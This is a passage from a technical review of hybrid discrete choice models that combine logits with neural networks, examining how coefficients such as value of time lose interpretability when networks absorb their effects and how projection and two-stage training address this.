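The values of time are harder to accept. On the same survey, the L-MNL lowered the value of time from 116 to 64 francs an hour, while TasteNet raised it. Han and colleagues attribute the increase to a group of travellers with very high values that the logits fail to capture, and trust the new figures because the model predicts better. But they fixed the cost coefficient at −1 to read the value of time directly from the time coefficient. A logit already fixes the scale of the noise, and their formula has no extra parameter to let that scale vary,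 so fixing the cost coefficient as well restricts the model. As the model explains more of the noise, the time coefficient can grow but the cost coefficient cannot, which raises their ratio. In the L-MNL, where both coefficients were free, the cost coefficient grew by far the most. Some of TasteNet's increase may therefore be an artefact of fixing the cost coefficient.

Han and colleagues call a model interpretable if it gives credible answers to "what if" questions about particular people. To check this, they changed one characteristic at a time and plotted the resulting coefficients. For a male commuter aged between 39 and 54, for example, TasteNet's value of car time rises steadily with income, whereas the most detailed logit's does not. The sign limits guarantee part of this credibility, but experts have to judge the rest because nobody knows the true values. TasteNet keeps the effect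 of each attribute linear. Because a person's coefficients do not depend on the available options, the model's predictions for each person still have the red bus problem.

### Categories with one number for each option

Arkoudi, Azevedo and Pereira (2021), in *Combining Discrete Choice Models and Neural Networks through Embeddings*, keep one set of coefficients for everyone and change how the model represents categories such as ticket type or the canton where a trip starts. They borrow the idea of an embedding, a list of learned numbers that stands for a word or category. The numbers in an embedding usually have no individual meaning. In their model, the E-MNL, each list has exactly one number per option, so a ticket type in the Swissmetro data has one number for the train, one for Swissmetro and one for the car:

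Vᵢₙ = B · xᵢₙ + B′ · qᵢₙ

Here q contains option i's numbers for person n's categories. Arkoudi and colleagues require the coefficients B′ to be positive, so a positive number for the train always means the category makes the train more attractive.

Arkoudi and colleagues count all 260 of the E-MNL's parameters as interpretable. That is fair, but the E-MNL is an ordinary logit in another notation. A coefficient of 2 times a category number of 0.5 adds 1 to the train's utility, and a logit with a separate constant for each category and option could add that 1 directly. A coefficient of 1 and a category number of 1 would give the same result, so only the product has a definite value. The size of a coefficient in B′ therefore cannot show that ticket type matters more than income, although Arkoudi and colleagues present such comparisons as an advantage.

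| Model | Training log-likelihood | Test log-likelihood | Parameters | Counted as readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit with category constants | −4903 | −1928 | 130 | 130 |
| E-MNL | −4913 | −1231 | 260 | 260 |
| E-MNL with a network (EL-MNL) | −4092 | −1098 | 845 | 260 |

The first two models have almost the same training results, as expected. The huge gap between their test results is strange. Arkoudi and colleagues blame overfitting, but a model with 130 coefficients fitted to 7,234 answers should not fail so badly, and Sifringer and colleagues' logit with all the variables scored −1322 on the same test answers. The score of −1928 may come from a few rare categories with extreme coefficients, or from an error, so it is not good evidence for embeddings.

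The EL-MNL gives each category two extra numbers, which feed a small network with 15 hidden neurons. The network's output is then added to the utility, as in the L-MNL. Over 30 training runs, the EL-MNL's average test score is ten points better than the best L-MNL's −1108, with a standard deviation of 14, so the two perform about equally well, but the EL-MNL has roughly half as many parameters. Arkoudi and colleagues argue that the model keeps the categories readable because the readable part and the network use different numbers. But both sets of numbers come from the same category, so if a traveller changes from a single ticket to an annual pass, the network's output changes too, and the readable numbers give only part of the effect. Time, cost and frequency do not enter the network, so their coefficients still give their full effect on utility.

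### Scores that depend on the other options

Wong and Farooq (2019), in *ResLogit*, address the red bus problem. Their model starts with the utilities V of an ordinary logit and passes the whole list through a series of layers:

h⁽⁰⁾ = V

h⁽ᵐ⁾ = h⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾ − ln(1 + exp(W⁽ᵐ⁾ h⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾))

A softmax then turns the last list into probabilities. Each W is a square table of weights with one row and one column per option, so the correction to the car's score can depend on the train's score. The function ln(1 + exp(x)), called softplus, is close to zero when x is very negative and close to x when x is large. It is always positive, so every layer lowers every score, but only the differences between the reductions affect the probabilities. If all the weights are zero, each layer lowers every score by ln 2 and the model is a plain logit.

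Each layer in ResLogit adjusts the previous scores instead of replacing them. This design, called a skip connection, makes deep networks easier to train because it gives the training signal an additional, direct route back to the coefficients. In an ordinary deep network, the signal has to pass through every layer and can shrink to almost nothing on the way.

Here is one layer applied to the car and the train. The weight from each option to itself is zero, and the weight from each to the other is −1. Wong and Farooq use −1 in an example where cars and buses compete for the same road.

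| | Utility V | Weighted input | Softplus | New score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | −2.2 | 2.1 | 2.216 | −4.416 | 0.475 | 0.497 |
| Train | −2.1 | 2.2 | 2.305 | −4.405 | 0.525 | 0.503 |

If the train becomes ten minutes slower, its utility falls by 0.2, as in the plain logit, and its new score is −4.605. But the car's score also falls, to −4.596, because the train's utility is part of the car's correction. The odds of choosing the train are multiplied by 0.98, compared with 0.82 in the plain logit. The time coefficient is still −0.02 per minute, but its effect on the odds is only about a tenth as large as in the plain logit. With cross weights of −2 instead of −1, a slower train would gain passengers.

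So β no longer gives the marginal effect of a variable, and even its sign may be misleading. Trade-offs within one option still hold, because time and cost enter the layers only through V. If the train becomes ten minutes slower and four francs cheaper, its utility and every probability stay the same, so the value of time is still 24 francs an hour.

The red bus example shows how the layers relax independence of irrelevant alternatives. Wong and Farooq give the car and both buses a utility of 1, set the weights between the two buses to 1 and all others to zero, and obtain 0.482 for the car and 0.259 for each bus. This is close to the sensible answer of one half and two quarters. But they chose the weights by hand, and the result depends on the level of the utilities, which makes no difference in a plain logit. If all three utilities are 0, the same weights give one third each. If all three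 are −1, the car's share falls to 0.255, which is further from one half than the plain logit's one third. Training can find a suitable combination of levels and weights when the data include all the options, but it can't learn the row and column of weights for a bus that does not exist yet.

Wong and Farooq tested the model on 60,365 trips that smartphones recorded in Montreal in 2016, with seven possible modes. A 16-layer ResLogit correctly predicted the mode of 76.7 per cent of the held-out trips, compared with 72.0 per cent for the logit, and used 922 parameters instead of 138. Ordinary networks of the same depths had worse log-likelihoods than the logit, but Wong and Farooq had not tuned them. They also used the same held-out trips to decide when to stop training and to measure accuracy. The inputs include the speed and duration of the recorded trip. Somebody moving at five kilometres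 an hour is probably walking, so the task is partly to recognise the mode being used rather than to forecast a choice.

Wong and Farooq conclude that ResLogit improves predictions "without sacrificing model interpretability", but the fitted coefficients make the claim about interpretability doubtful. The coefficient for trip distance by car changes from 0.354 in the logit to −0.113 in ResLogit, and the coefficient for walking time changes from 0.863 to −0.752. Wong and Farooq interpret several such changes as discoveries about travellers, but the layers may reverse or cancel the effect that a coefficient suggests. The coefficients also depend on the number of layers. For car trips, the ratio between the coefficients for trip time and for leaving between 8 and 10 in the morning is −0.18 with two layers, 0.08 with four, −0.26 with eight and 0.75 with sixteen. Wong and Farooq concede that these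 values may not be entirely stable.

The weights are easy to misread as well. In the first layer, the weight from public transport to cycling is 1.55. In Wong and Farooq's formula, a positive weight increases the amount subtracted from the cycling score, so better public transport lowers that score in this layer. They nevertheless interpret the weight to mean that better public transport increases cycling. Elasticities, which they calculate by running the whole model, are a better guide to its behaviour. These also differ from the logit's. When trips become 1 per cent longer, the car's share rises by 0.18 per cent in the logit and falls by 0.10 per cent in ResLogit.

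### Choosing a route through Tokyo

Ma and Seo (2025), in *Incorporating Graph Neural Networks into Route Choice Models*, extend this kind of correction to drivers' routes. A city has far too many routes to list as options, so they start from the recursive logit, which treats a route as a series of choices between the next stretches of road, or links. A driver on link k weighs the utility v of each next link a together with the value R of the rest of the journey from there:

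R(k) = ln Σₐ exp(v(a | k) + R(a))

R is zero at the destination, and the probability of taking link a is exp(v(a | k) + R(a) − R(k)). The readable part has four estimated coefficients, for travel time, speed, right turns and the number of links.

A first hybrid corrects each v with ResLogit-style layers, using the other turns available at the same junction. A second adds a graph neural network, which passes information between connected points, so that the scores of nearby links also affect the correction. Ma and Seo compare the two in an invented network with four routes. In their made-up data, removing one link raises one route's share by 32 per cent and another's by 6 per cent. The first hybrid has to raise both by the same 13 per cent, because the missing link does not affect any junction score that distinguishes them. The graph version reproduces both changes. However, the log-likelihoods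 are −229.4 and −229.1, so with 100 drivers in each situation the data give little reason to prefer either model.

The main test used 547,222 trips on 1,026 links over five weekdays. Ma and Seo trained the models on the first three days, tuned them on the fourth and tested them on the fifth.

| Model | Parameters | Average probability of the true route | Time coefficient | Speed coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
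| Recursive logit | 4 | 0.526 | −0.737 | 0.087 |
| Nested recursive logit | 7 | 0.557 | −0.762 | 0.396 |
| Hybrid, same junction only | 7,158 | 0.756 | −0.603 | −0.007 |
| Hybrid with graph network | 77,569 | 0.761 | −0.600 | −0.023 |

The hybrids are much more accurate than the readable models, and Ma and Seo report that they remain ahead when whole time periods or destinations are missing from the training data. This is stronger evidence than a random split would give, because the models must predict situations they were not trained on. But almost all of the gain comes from the simpler correction, and the graph network adds half a percentage point and 70,000 parameters. The weights also belong to particular pairs of links in this road network, so a planner forecasting traffic on a new road would have no weights for it.

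Ma and Seo acknowledge more openly than most that the correction improves accuracy "at the cost of behavioral transparency", in their model as in other hybrids. For example, the speed coefficient is positive in the recursive logit, which suggests that drivers prefer faster roads, but in both hybrids it is slightly negative and not clearly different from zero. The trade-off between turning and travel time is more stable. A right turn, which crosses oncoming traffic in Japan, is equivalent to 2.2 minutes of travel time in the recursive logit and 2.6 in the graph hybrid.

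To control the trade-off between accuracy and transparency, they add a penalty to the loss:

Loss = −log-likelihood + λ · (sum of the squared correction weights)

A larger λ shrinks the correction and makes the predictions worse. At λ = 2 the speed coefficient is positive again, and the time coefficient is closer to the recursive logit's. Ma and Seo regard this as better interpretability. The coefficients do account for more of what the model computes, but the larger penalty does not make them describe drivers more accurately. A strong enough penalty would bring back the recursive logit and the errors the correction was meant to fix.

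### A dial between theory and network

Wang, Mo and Zhao (2020), in *Theory-based residual neural networks*, put the trade-off into the formula for utility:

v = (1 − δ) · V_theory + δ · V_network

The model is pure theory at δ = 0 and a pure neural network at δ = 1. Both parts receive all the variables. Wang and colleagues prefer to fit the theory first and then the network, because a network trained at the same time might absorb everything the theory could explain.

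They tried the method with three theories. A logit predicted how people in Singapore would travel, including by self-driving car. Prospect theory, in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains and overweight small probabilities, predicted choices between gambles. Hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to immediate rewards, predicted choices between money now and money later.

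| Test accuracy | Travel in Singapore | Gambles | Money now or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory alone | 50.6% | 69.2% | 56.7% |
| δ = 0.00001 | 53.1% | 75.6% | 68.9% |
| Best δ | 57.0% (δ = 0.008) | 89.2% (δ = 0.9) | 77.6% (δ = 0.05) |
| Network alone | 55.8% | 88.3% | 71.2% |

This is the only comparison in this section that includes the same network without the theory, and the mixture beats that network on all three datasets. In Singapore, the mixture predicts only about 20 more of the 1,648 test answers correctly, and Wang and colleagues chose the best δ on the test data. They recommend a separate validation set for practical use. The theory improves the probabilities more than the accuracy. In Singapore, the average log-likelihood is −2.86 for the network alone, −1.25 for the logit and −1.24 for the best mixture. The network often gives the true choice a very low probability, and adding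 the logit largely corrects this. With a deeper network, the mixture at δ = 0.008 still predicts 56.4 per cent of choices correctly, but its log-likelihood drops to −3.12, far below the plain logit's.

In practice, δ mainly controls how easily training can move the predictions away from the theory, not how much of a prediction comes from the network. At δ = 0.00001, the network's weight is one in 100,000, yet accuracy on the money choices rises by 12 points. Nothing limits the size of the network's output, so training can compensate for a tiny δ by making the output very large. In the two-step version, the first step fits the logit after multiplying it by the theory's weight, 1 − δ, so the logit's coefficients can also grow to cancel that factor. Wang and colleagues use the best δ to judge how complete a theory is, and conclude that prospect theory has the most room for improvement, but the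 best δ partly reflects how they trained the network.

The mixture gives an analyst smoother behaviour, but not coefficients with a full meaning. In the Singapore data, the network alone predicts that a bus becomes more attractive as its fare first rises, while the mixture predicts that it generally becomes less attractive. When the fare rises by 1 per cent, the bus's share falls by 0.6 per cent in the logit, 1.8 per cent in the network and 0.9 per cent in the mixture. The mixture still produces some odd results, such as a fall in walking when bus fares go up. Wang and colleagues call the mixture more interpretable than the logit because they define an interpretable model as one that comes close to people's true behaviour. They acknowledge that their conclusion would be different if "interpretable" meant that a person can work through the model in their head.

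| Design | What an analyst can read directly | What requires running the network |
|---|---|---|
| L-MNL (added term) | Full effect on utility of each variable kept out of the network | Predicted shares, and effects of all other variables |
| TasteNet | A person's value of time, once the network has set the coefficients | How income, age or purpose leads to those coefficients |
| E-MNL (embeddings) | Effect of every variable and category, as a product of two numbers | Nothing |
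| EL-MNL (embeddings and a network) | Effects of time, cost and frequency on utility | Full effect of any category |
| ResLogit | Trade-offs between attributes of a single option | Size and direction of any response |
| Tokyo route hybrids | Rough trade-offs, such as minutes per right turn | Any change in the use of a route |
| Theory and network mixed by δ | The theory's coefficients, which give only part of each effect | Value of time and all responses |

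## When the network takes over the readable part

Some of the hybrids described so far give the same variable to both the readable part and the network, so a coefficient may show only part of that variable's effect. The two parts can divide the effect in many ways without changing the forecasts, and training does not favor the division the analyst intended.

### Three models with the same forecasts

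In the car and train example, the time coefficient was −0.02 per minute and the cost coefficient was −0.05 per franc. Suppose a network also receives the cost of each option and adds some multiple of that cost to the option's score.

| Cost coefficient | Neural term | Car score | Train score | Probability of train | Time ÷ cost, francs per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | none | −2.2 | −2.1 | 0.525 | 24 |
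| −0.01 | −0.04 × cost | −2.2 | −2.1 | 0.525 | 120 |
| −0.10 | +0.05 × cost | −2.2 | −2.1 | 0.525 | 12 |

All three models give every traveller the same probabilities at any fare, so they fit any test data equally well. In each of them, one more franc lowers an option's total score by 0.05, so the value of an hour implied by the whole model is still 24 francs. But an analyst who divides the time coefficient by the cost coefficient, as in an ordinary logit, gets 24, 120 or 12. Forcing the cost coefficient to be negative doesn't help much, because any negative value gives the same probabilities if the network makes up the difference.

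Standard errors can also hide the problem, because they are small if the analyst holds the network's weights fixed. In these models the network can exactly offset any change in the cost coefficient, leaving the log-likelihood unchanged, so the correct standard error is infinite.

### A proof for joint training

In their 2026 work on the Swissmetro survey and two other datasets, Wang and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the network never receives cost directly. Their hybrid uses a foundation model, a large network that its developers trained in advance on artificial tables of data. The foundation model receives the times, costs and personal characteristics and produces a list q of probabilities, one for each option. A small network g turns this list into a correction to the logit's scores:

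Vₖ = β · xₖ + gₖ(q)

The proof assumes that the cost of each option k is a continuous function of the probabilities, κₖ(q), so that cost can be recovered from q. It also assumes that the network can approximate any continuous function, and that training fits β and g together with no penalty on large weights.

Adding a number c to the cost coefficient of any best-fitting model and subtracting c · κₖ(q) from its correction changes the score of option k by c · costₖ − c · κₖ(q), which is zero. The new model therefore fits exactly as well as the old one, or arbitrarily close to as well if the network can only approximate the new correction. This works for every c that keeps the cost coefficient negative, so a continuous range of solutions fits equally well, and which one training reaches depends on where it starts. In the example, c = 0.04 leads from the first row of the table to the second.

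Keeping a variable out of the network doesn't stop the network from using it if the other inputs reveal it. In the Swissmetro data, for example, a network given the road distance could compute the cost of the car trip exactly.

Exact recovery is a demanding assumption, though, because three probabilities summarise many facts about a trip, and two travellers with different fares may well have the same three. Wang and colleagues point out that the log-likelihood is then nearly flat, but not exactly flat, so the data provide only a little information about the coefficient. They also argue that a small penalty on large weights doesn't solve the problem, because the solution it selects depends on how the penalty treats the network's weights, not on how travellers behave. Cross-validation can't choose between the solutions either, because they fit the held-out data equally well.

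Researchers who combine networks with equations from physics have the same difficulty. In the pendulum example from *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models*, the readable part is the equation of an ideal pendulum, and the network is supposed to supply only the friction and the outside force. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) warns that the network in such a model may fit all the variation in the data while the scientific parameters take arbitrary values. According to the same paper, a penalty on the network's contribution is easy to design when the two parts are added together, but it is unclear what to penalise in more complicated designs.

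### Joint training on three datasets

Wang and colleagues compared the cost coefficient of an ordinary logit with the one they got by training the logit and the correction together. Besides Swissmetro, they used 81,086 trips in London and 6,362 survey choices between wearable devices that differed in price, functions and security label. Mitra and TabPFN are the two foundation models. Each row averages ten runs on different random resamples of the training data.

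| Data and foundation model | Logit alone | Joint training | Logit ÷ joint | Range over ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro, Mitra | −0.794 | about −0.24 | 3.3 | 1.8 to 7.3 |
| Swissmetro, TabPFN | −0.794 | −0.184 | 4.3 | 1.9 to 10.0 |
| London, Mitra | −0.155 | −0.056 | 2.8 | 2.1 to 3.4 |
| Wearables, Mitra | −0.033 | −0.067 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Wearables, TabPFN | −0.033 | −0.065 | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.7 |

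On the two transport datasets, the cost coefficient shrank by a factor of 2.8 to 4.3. Since a better fit normally makes coefficients larger, the shrinkage suggests that the correction took over much of the effect of cost. There was no drop in accuracy to signal this. Accuracy was about the same as when Wang and colleagues fitted the logit first and froze it, or up to 1.4 percentage points higher.

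The value of time was also little help in detecting the problem. On Swissmetro it fell from 92 francs an hour in the logit to between 66 and 74. Since the cost coefficient had shrunk to less than a third, the time coefficient must have shrunk even more, and their ratio now reflected only the small part of each effect that the network had not absorbed. The new values are close to those that better-specified models give for this survey, so an analyst might reasonably take them for an improvement. They may be one, because the plain logit is not a reliable standard here.

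On the wearables data the coefficient doubled instead. This is consistent with the proof, which implies that the coefficient will be arbitrary but not necessarily small. Wang and colleagues also measured how well a random forest, a flexible prediction method, could recover each option's cost from q. It explained 27 to 54 per cent of the variance in cost in the transport data and 77 to 96 per cent in the wearables data. The coefficient therefore collapsed in the dataset where cost was harder to recover, the opposite of what one might expect. Every run used a different resample, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point. Refitting the same data from many starting points would have tested that more directly.

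Wang and colleagues also fitted a simpler model with no network of its own. It adds a multiple of log qₖ to each option's score and estimates that multiple together with β. In 16 of 50 runs, the cost coefficient reached its limit of zero, where the value of time is undefined. Nine of these were among the ten runs that combined Swissmetro with TabPFN. On the wearables data with TabPFN, the median amount buyers would pay for a security label came out at 411 dollars, compared with 15 in the plain logit. The model still passed the check that a higher price never makes an option more likely.

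The log-likelihood of a model like this has a single peak, so every run on the same data should end in the same place, and different starting points can't explain this failure. The cost coefficient is technically identifiable, but it can still be misleading because log qₖ already contains most of the effect of cost and the coefficient measures only what remains.

### How far the coefficients drift in simulated data

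With simulated choices, researchers set the true coefficients themselves, so they can directly measure the error in a model's estimates. Sifringer and colleagues generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 choices between two options for training and 200 for testing. Three variables, p, a and b, had simple linear effects, with coefficients of −1, 0.5 and 0.5. Two more, q and c, mattered only through their product. The researchers assumed the analyst did not know about this interaction.

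They compared four models. One logit had the correct formula, and the other included all five variables but left out the interaction. One hybrid gave all five variables to both parts. The other, an L-MNL, kept p, a and b in the readable part and gave the network only q and c.

| Model | Test accuracy | Error in the coefficient of p | Error in the coefficient of a | Error in their ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
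| Logit with the correct formula | 77% | 6.4% | 14.4% | 10.8% |
| Logit without the interaction | 66% | 26.7% | 26.7% | 15.5% |
| Hybrid with shared inputs | 75% | 60% | 74% | 460% |
| Hybrid with separate inputs | 76% | 7.1% | 15.2% | 11.3% |

The hybrid with separate inputs recovers the coefficients almost as well as the correct logit, whose errors come only from the limited sample. The hybrid with shared inputs is only one point less accurate, but its coefficients are badly wrong and their ratio is useless. The ratio is probably much further off than the coefficients because the network sometimes absorbs nearly all of a variable's effect, which leaves a coefficient close to zero in the denominator.

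The logit without the interaction predicts poorly, but its ratio is off by only 15.5 per cent, because leaving out the interaction shrinks its coefficients by similar proportions. An analyst who chose between this logit and the hybrid with shared inputs by accuracy would pick the hybrid, even though the error in its ratio is thirty times as large.

Sharing inputs also makes the uncertainty estimates unreliable. The true coefficients were compatible with the 95 per cent intervals in only 25.5 per cent of tests for the hybrid with shared inputs, compared with 95 per cent for the one with separate inputs. Even with separate inputs, an oversized network can distort the coefficients. Sifringer and colleagues tested hidden layers of up to 5,000 neurons. The coefficients stayed close to their true values with 10 to 100 neurons, but moved away from them in larger networks, which overfitted.

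Variables in the two parts can also be different but related. To test this, Sifringer and colleagues replaced q with a mixture of p and q:

q′ = s · p + √(1 − s²) · q

The network gets no information about p when s is 0 and receives p itself when s is 1. Up to a correlation of about 0.4, the hybrid estimated the coefficients practically as well as the correct logit. The hybrid's errors grew at higher correlations, and above about 0.8 it did worse than an ordinary logit.

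These thresholds apply to a simple mixture of two variables, and a correlation table can miss stronger connections. On the wearables data, a linear regression on q explained only 8 to 23 per cent of the variance in price, far less than the random forest did. A better test is therefore to train a flexible model to predict each readable variable from the network's inputs. Accurate predictions are a warning sign.

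Removing every related variable from the network can distort the coefficients in a different way. In another simulation by Sifringer and colleagues, an option's price depended partly on a variable that also affected people's choices directly. A logit that left this variable out gave the wrong ratio between the coefficients, while a hybrid whose network received it recovered the right one. The analyst therefore has to include such variables somewhere, while trying not to give the network a substitute for price itself.

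### Making the network's output orthogonal

Statisticians have studied the same problem in semi-structured regression, which adds a network to a regression model. Rügamer, Kolb and Klein (2020), in *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression*, let the two parts share variables but remove from the network's output everything that a linear combination of the readable terms could reproduce. Sharing variables, rather than giving each part separate inputs, lets the coefficients describe the main trends while the network looks for curves and interactions that nobody specified in advance. *Semi-structured multi-state delinquency model for mortgage default* (2026) gives both parts the same borrower data for this reason.

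Let X be a table with one row for each observation and one column for each readable term, including a constant, and let u be the list of the network's outputs. The projection matrix is

P = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

Multiplying u by P gives the fitted values from an ordinary linear regression of u on the readable terms. Multiplying it by I − P, where I is the identity matrix, gives the residuals. The model's scores are then

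η = Xβ + (I − P)u

The residuals are orthogonal to every column of X, so they have no linear trend in any readable term. The network can no longer include a multiple of cost, so each set of scores corresponds to only one value of β. In the second row of the first table, for example, regressing the neural term on cost gives a slope of −0.04 and leaves no residual. Adding that slope to the coefficient of −0.01 restores both the −0.05 and the 24 francs an hour.

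Rügamer and colleagues apply the projection during training, which has practical drawbacks. Networks usually train on small batches of data, and if a batch has fewer rows than there are readable terms, the projection removes the network's output entirely. Rügamer (2023), in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*, proposes training the hybrid without restrictions and making the correction once, at the end:

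new β = β + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀu, and new u = (I − P)u

The correction subtracts from the network whatever it adds to the readable part, so the forecasts stay exactly the same. In simulations with coefficients between −2.5 and 2.5, the uncorrected hybrid's estimates were typically off by more than 1.5, about the average size of the coefficients. Both forms of projection generally recovered the coefficients well, though the version applied during training sometimes failed.

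Rügamer also compared the hybrids with the same networks on their own. The table gives the mean squared error (lower is better) on four standard datasets for the best of four network sizes.

| Dataset | Readable part alone | Projection during training | Projection afterwards | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 120 | 110 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Concrete | 7.1 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Diabetes | 140 | 120 | 57 | 58 |
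| Yacht | 3.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The hybrid corrected after training is as accurate as the network alone, within the variation between test splits. The hybrid that uses the projection during training is hardly more accurate than its readable part. In theory both versions can represent the same functions given enough data, so the difference comes from how hard the restricted model is to train.

The later correction adds an explanation without any loss of accuracy because the readable part does not restrict the forecasts. Training can shape the model in any way that fits the data, and the corrected coefficients summarise the result afterwards.

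In real data, a network can take over the readable part completely. In *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks* (2024), Rügamer, Liew and colleagues predicted joint moments, the turning forces at a person's joints, from wearable motion sensors. Before the correction, the readable part showed no effect from a rotation sensor on the shin. After it, clear patterns appeared, such as a link between faster rotation early in the movement and a lower sideways moment at the hip. The takeover can also be partial. When Rügamer fitted a hybrid to US flight delays, the correction barely changed most effects but considerably enlarged those of the scheduled departure and arrival times.

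### What the projection leaves open

The projection moves only the linear part of an effect into the coefficient and leaves the rest in the network. Suppose the cost coefficient is −0.01 and the network has learned a term of −0.001 × cost². If fares of 10, 20 and 30 francs are equally common, the best straight line through that term has a slope of −0.04, so the corrected coefficient is −0.05. If the fares are 30, 40 and 50 francs, the slope is −0.08 and the corrected coefficient is −0.09. The value of time is 24 francs an hour in the first sample and 13 in the second, although the trained model is the same. The corrected coefficient is an average over the people in the data, so it can differ from the effect at a particular fare. At 10 francs, for example, the full effect of another franc is −0.03.

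A more serious problem arises when the network also receives variables that the readable part lacks. Suppose employers pay for half of the trips, these trips cost 30 francs while the others cost 20, and the network correctly adds 0.3 to the score when an employer pays. A regression of this bonus on cost has a slope of 0.03. The projection therefore changes a correct cost coefficient of −0.05 to −0.02, and the value of time rises from 24 to 60 francs an hour. Here the projection restores the bias that the network had removed, and this cannot be seen in the forecasts.

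Rügamer and colleagues avoid this when they can by skipping the projection for a network that shares no variables with the readable part. An analyst could use one network for the shared variables and another for the rest, but the model would then miss interactions between the two groups. The projection guarantees a unique answer, but whether that answer describes the effect of cost depends on which variables are in the readable part.

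*LiD-GLM* (2026) combines the projection with two other safeguards. It starts the readable coefficients at the values from an ordinary regression and limits how sharply the network's output can change. These measures reduce the takeover in its experiments, but the method still needs a projection after training for full identifiability.

### Checks on a trained hybrid

A simple check is to change one readable variable and record how much each part of the score moves. For the second model in the first table, one more franc lowers the readable score by 0.01 and the neural term by 0.04, so the coefficient gives only a fifth of the effect. The analyst has to recalculate everything that depends on the variable, including the predictions of any foundation model, or the check will miss indirect effects.

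Another check is to remove each part in turn without retraining. Without its neural term, the same model gives the car a score of −1.4 and the train −1.7, so the probability of the train falls from 0.525 to 0.43. Some change is normal, since the network is there to improve the forecasts. A more worrying result is that removing the readable part barely changes the forecasts, because the network is then making them by itself. Retraining the network without the readable part is a separate test, which shows whether the readable part improves the forecasts or reduces their accuracy.

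The analyst should also fit the model to the same data several times with different random seeds, and compare the coefficients and the ratios that matter for decisions. If these vary by much more than their standard errors, the data do not determine them. Agreement between the runs is weaker evidence that the data do determine them than it seems. If every run starts the readable coefficients at the same values, as in *LiD-GLM*, the runs may stay close together even though other solutions fit equally well, so the starting values should vary too. Wang and colleagues' model with log qₖ would still pass this check every time.

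Rügamer measures the readable part's overall contribution by dividing the variance of the readable score by the variance of the total score. This works only after the projection, when the two parts are uncorrelated and their shares add up to one. Before the projection, in the second model of the first table, the readable part accounts for 4 per cent of the variance due to cost and the network for 64 per cent. The other 32 per cent comes from the correlation between the two and can't be assigned to either. In a choice model, the analyst should calculate these shares from differences between the options' scores, since only those differences affect the forecasts.

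## Fitting the readable part first and limiting what the network may change

Two-stage training prevents the network from taking over the readable part, which the checks above can only reveal. The analyst fits the readable part alone, freezes its coefficients, and then trains the network to improve the forecasts. In the car and train example, the first stage gives −0.02 per minute and −0.05 per franc, and the network cannot change these numbers afterwards. They also don't depend on the starting point, because a logit on its own normally has a single best fit.

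Freezing a coefficient does not fix the variable's whole effect, though, because a network that also takes cost as an input can offset part of the frozen cost coefficient. At the start of the second stage, doing so would not improve the fit, since the logit has already found the best linear effect of cost for its own formula. That changes once the network uses information the logit lacked, such as who pays for the ticket. Two-stage training therefore works only with a limit on how the network may respond to the variables whose effects should be interpretable.

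Freezing also lets researchers measure what the second part adds. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Reference Pose Residuals*, predict whether a passer-by is about to touch a robot. They train a small network on the person's position and size in the camera image, freeze it, and then train a second network on body posture to correct the first network's score. The correction starts at zero, so any later change in the score comes from posture. On recordings from a robot not used in training, posture raised average precision (how well a model ranks real contacts above the rest) from 0.277 to 0.321. When they swapped the training and test robots, posture gave no measurable gain.

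They also trained a matched model from the same starting point but let its position network keep changing. The frozen version had no higher precision than this model, but only the frozen version shows how much of each score comes from posture. The split between the two parts is exact, but neither part is readable, because the frozen part is also a network, with 6,337 weights.

### DeepLogit and the price of fixed coefficients

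*DeepLogit* applies two-stage training to public transport routes in Singapore. It uses fare card records from one weekday in February 2018, when passengers made about 4.5 million journeys. The records include only the chosen route, so the researchers generated the alternatives themselves, keeping the five fastest routes in each of six categories such as "bus only" or "rail then bus". Each route has a travel time, a fare, a walking time and a number of transfers, all on a logarithmic scale. Another 93 variables describe the type of fare card and the land use around the stations.

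The researchers first fitted a logit. They then froze the coefficients of the four route variables and added either a transformer (the network design behind modern language models) or the squares and products of variables. For comparison, they also trained versions with all the coefficients free.

| Model | Time coefficient | Fare coefficient | Accuracy | Log-likelihood per journey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
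| Logit | −2.48 | −1 (fixed) | 75.1% | −0.781 |
| Squares and products, free | −0.84 | +0.28 | 78.7% | −0.675 |
| Squares and products, frozen | −2.45 | −1 (fixed) | 77.8% | −0.707 |
| Transformer, free | −2.26 | −0.09 | 83.6% | −0.496 |
| Transformer, frozen | −2.45 | −1 (fixed) | 82.9% | −0.524 |

The "cost of parameter interpretability" is the accuracy a network loses when its coefficients must keep the logit's values. This loss is 0.9 percentage points for the simpler design and 0.7 for the transformer, and *DeepLogit* rounds both to 1 per cent. The "benefit of learning" is the accuracy the hybrid with frozen coefficients gains over the logit. The transformer gains about 8 points. For the simpler design, the published summary reports 4 points, but the gain calculated from the accuracies is 2.7. Measured by log-likelihood, freezing the coefficients loses about 30 per cent of the simpler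 network's improvement over the logit and 10 per cent of the transformer's.

These losses in accuracy are small and imprecisely measured. In a third version with squares and products, the researchers kept the fare coefficient at −1 and freed the other three. This model can reproduce the frozen one, so it should fit the training data at least as well. Its log-likelihood was worse (−0.718 against −0.708), which means training had not found the best solution. Differences of this size may therefore come from the training as much as from the constraint. The researchers also used the same data to decide when to stop training and to report accuracy.

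A frozen coefficient may not capture a variable's full effect. The simpler frozen model has 4,478 parameters, which is exactly the number needed for the 93 other variables with their squares and products (4,464) plus the four route variables with theirs (14). Walking time therefore apparently still enters through its square and its products with the other route variables. Consistent with this, the model predicts that for walks of less than 15 minutes, a longer walk makes a route more attractive, despite a frozen coefficient of −2.89. The researchers suggest this is because people walk further to reach the metro than a bus stop. The problem does not appear in the frozen transformer, where the four route variables bypass the network entirely.

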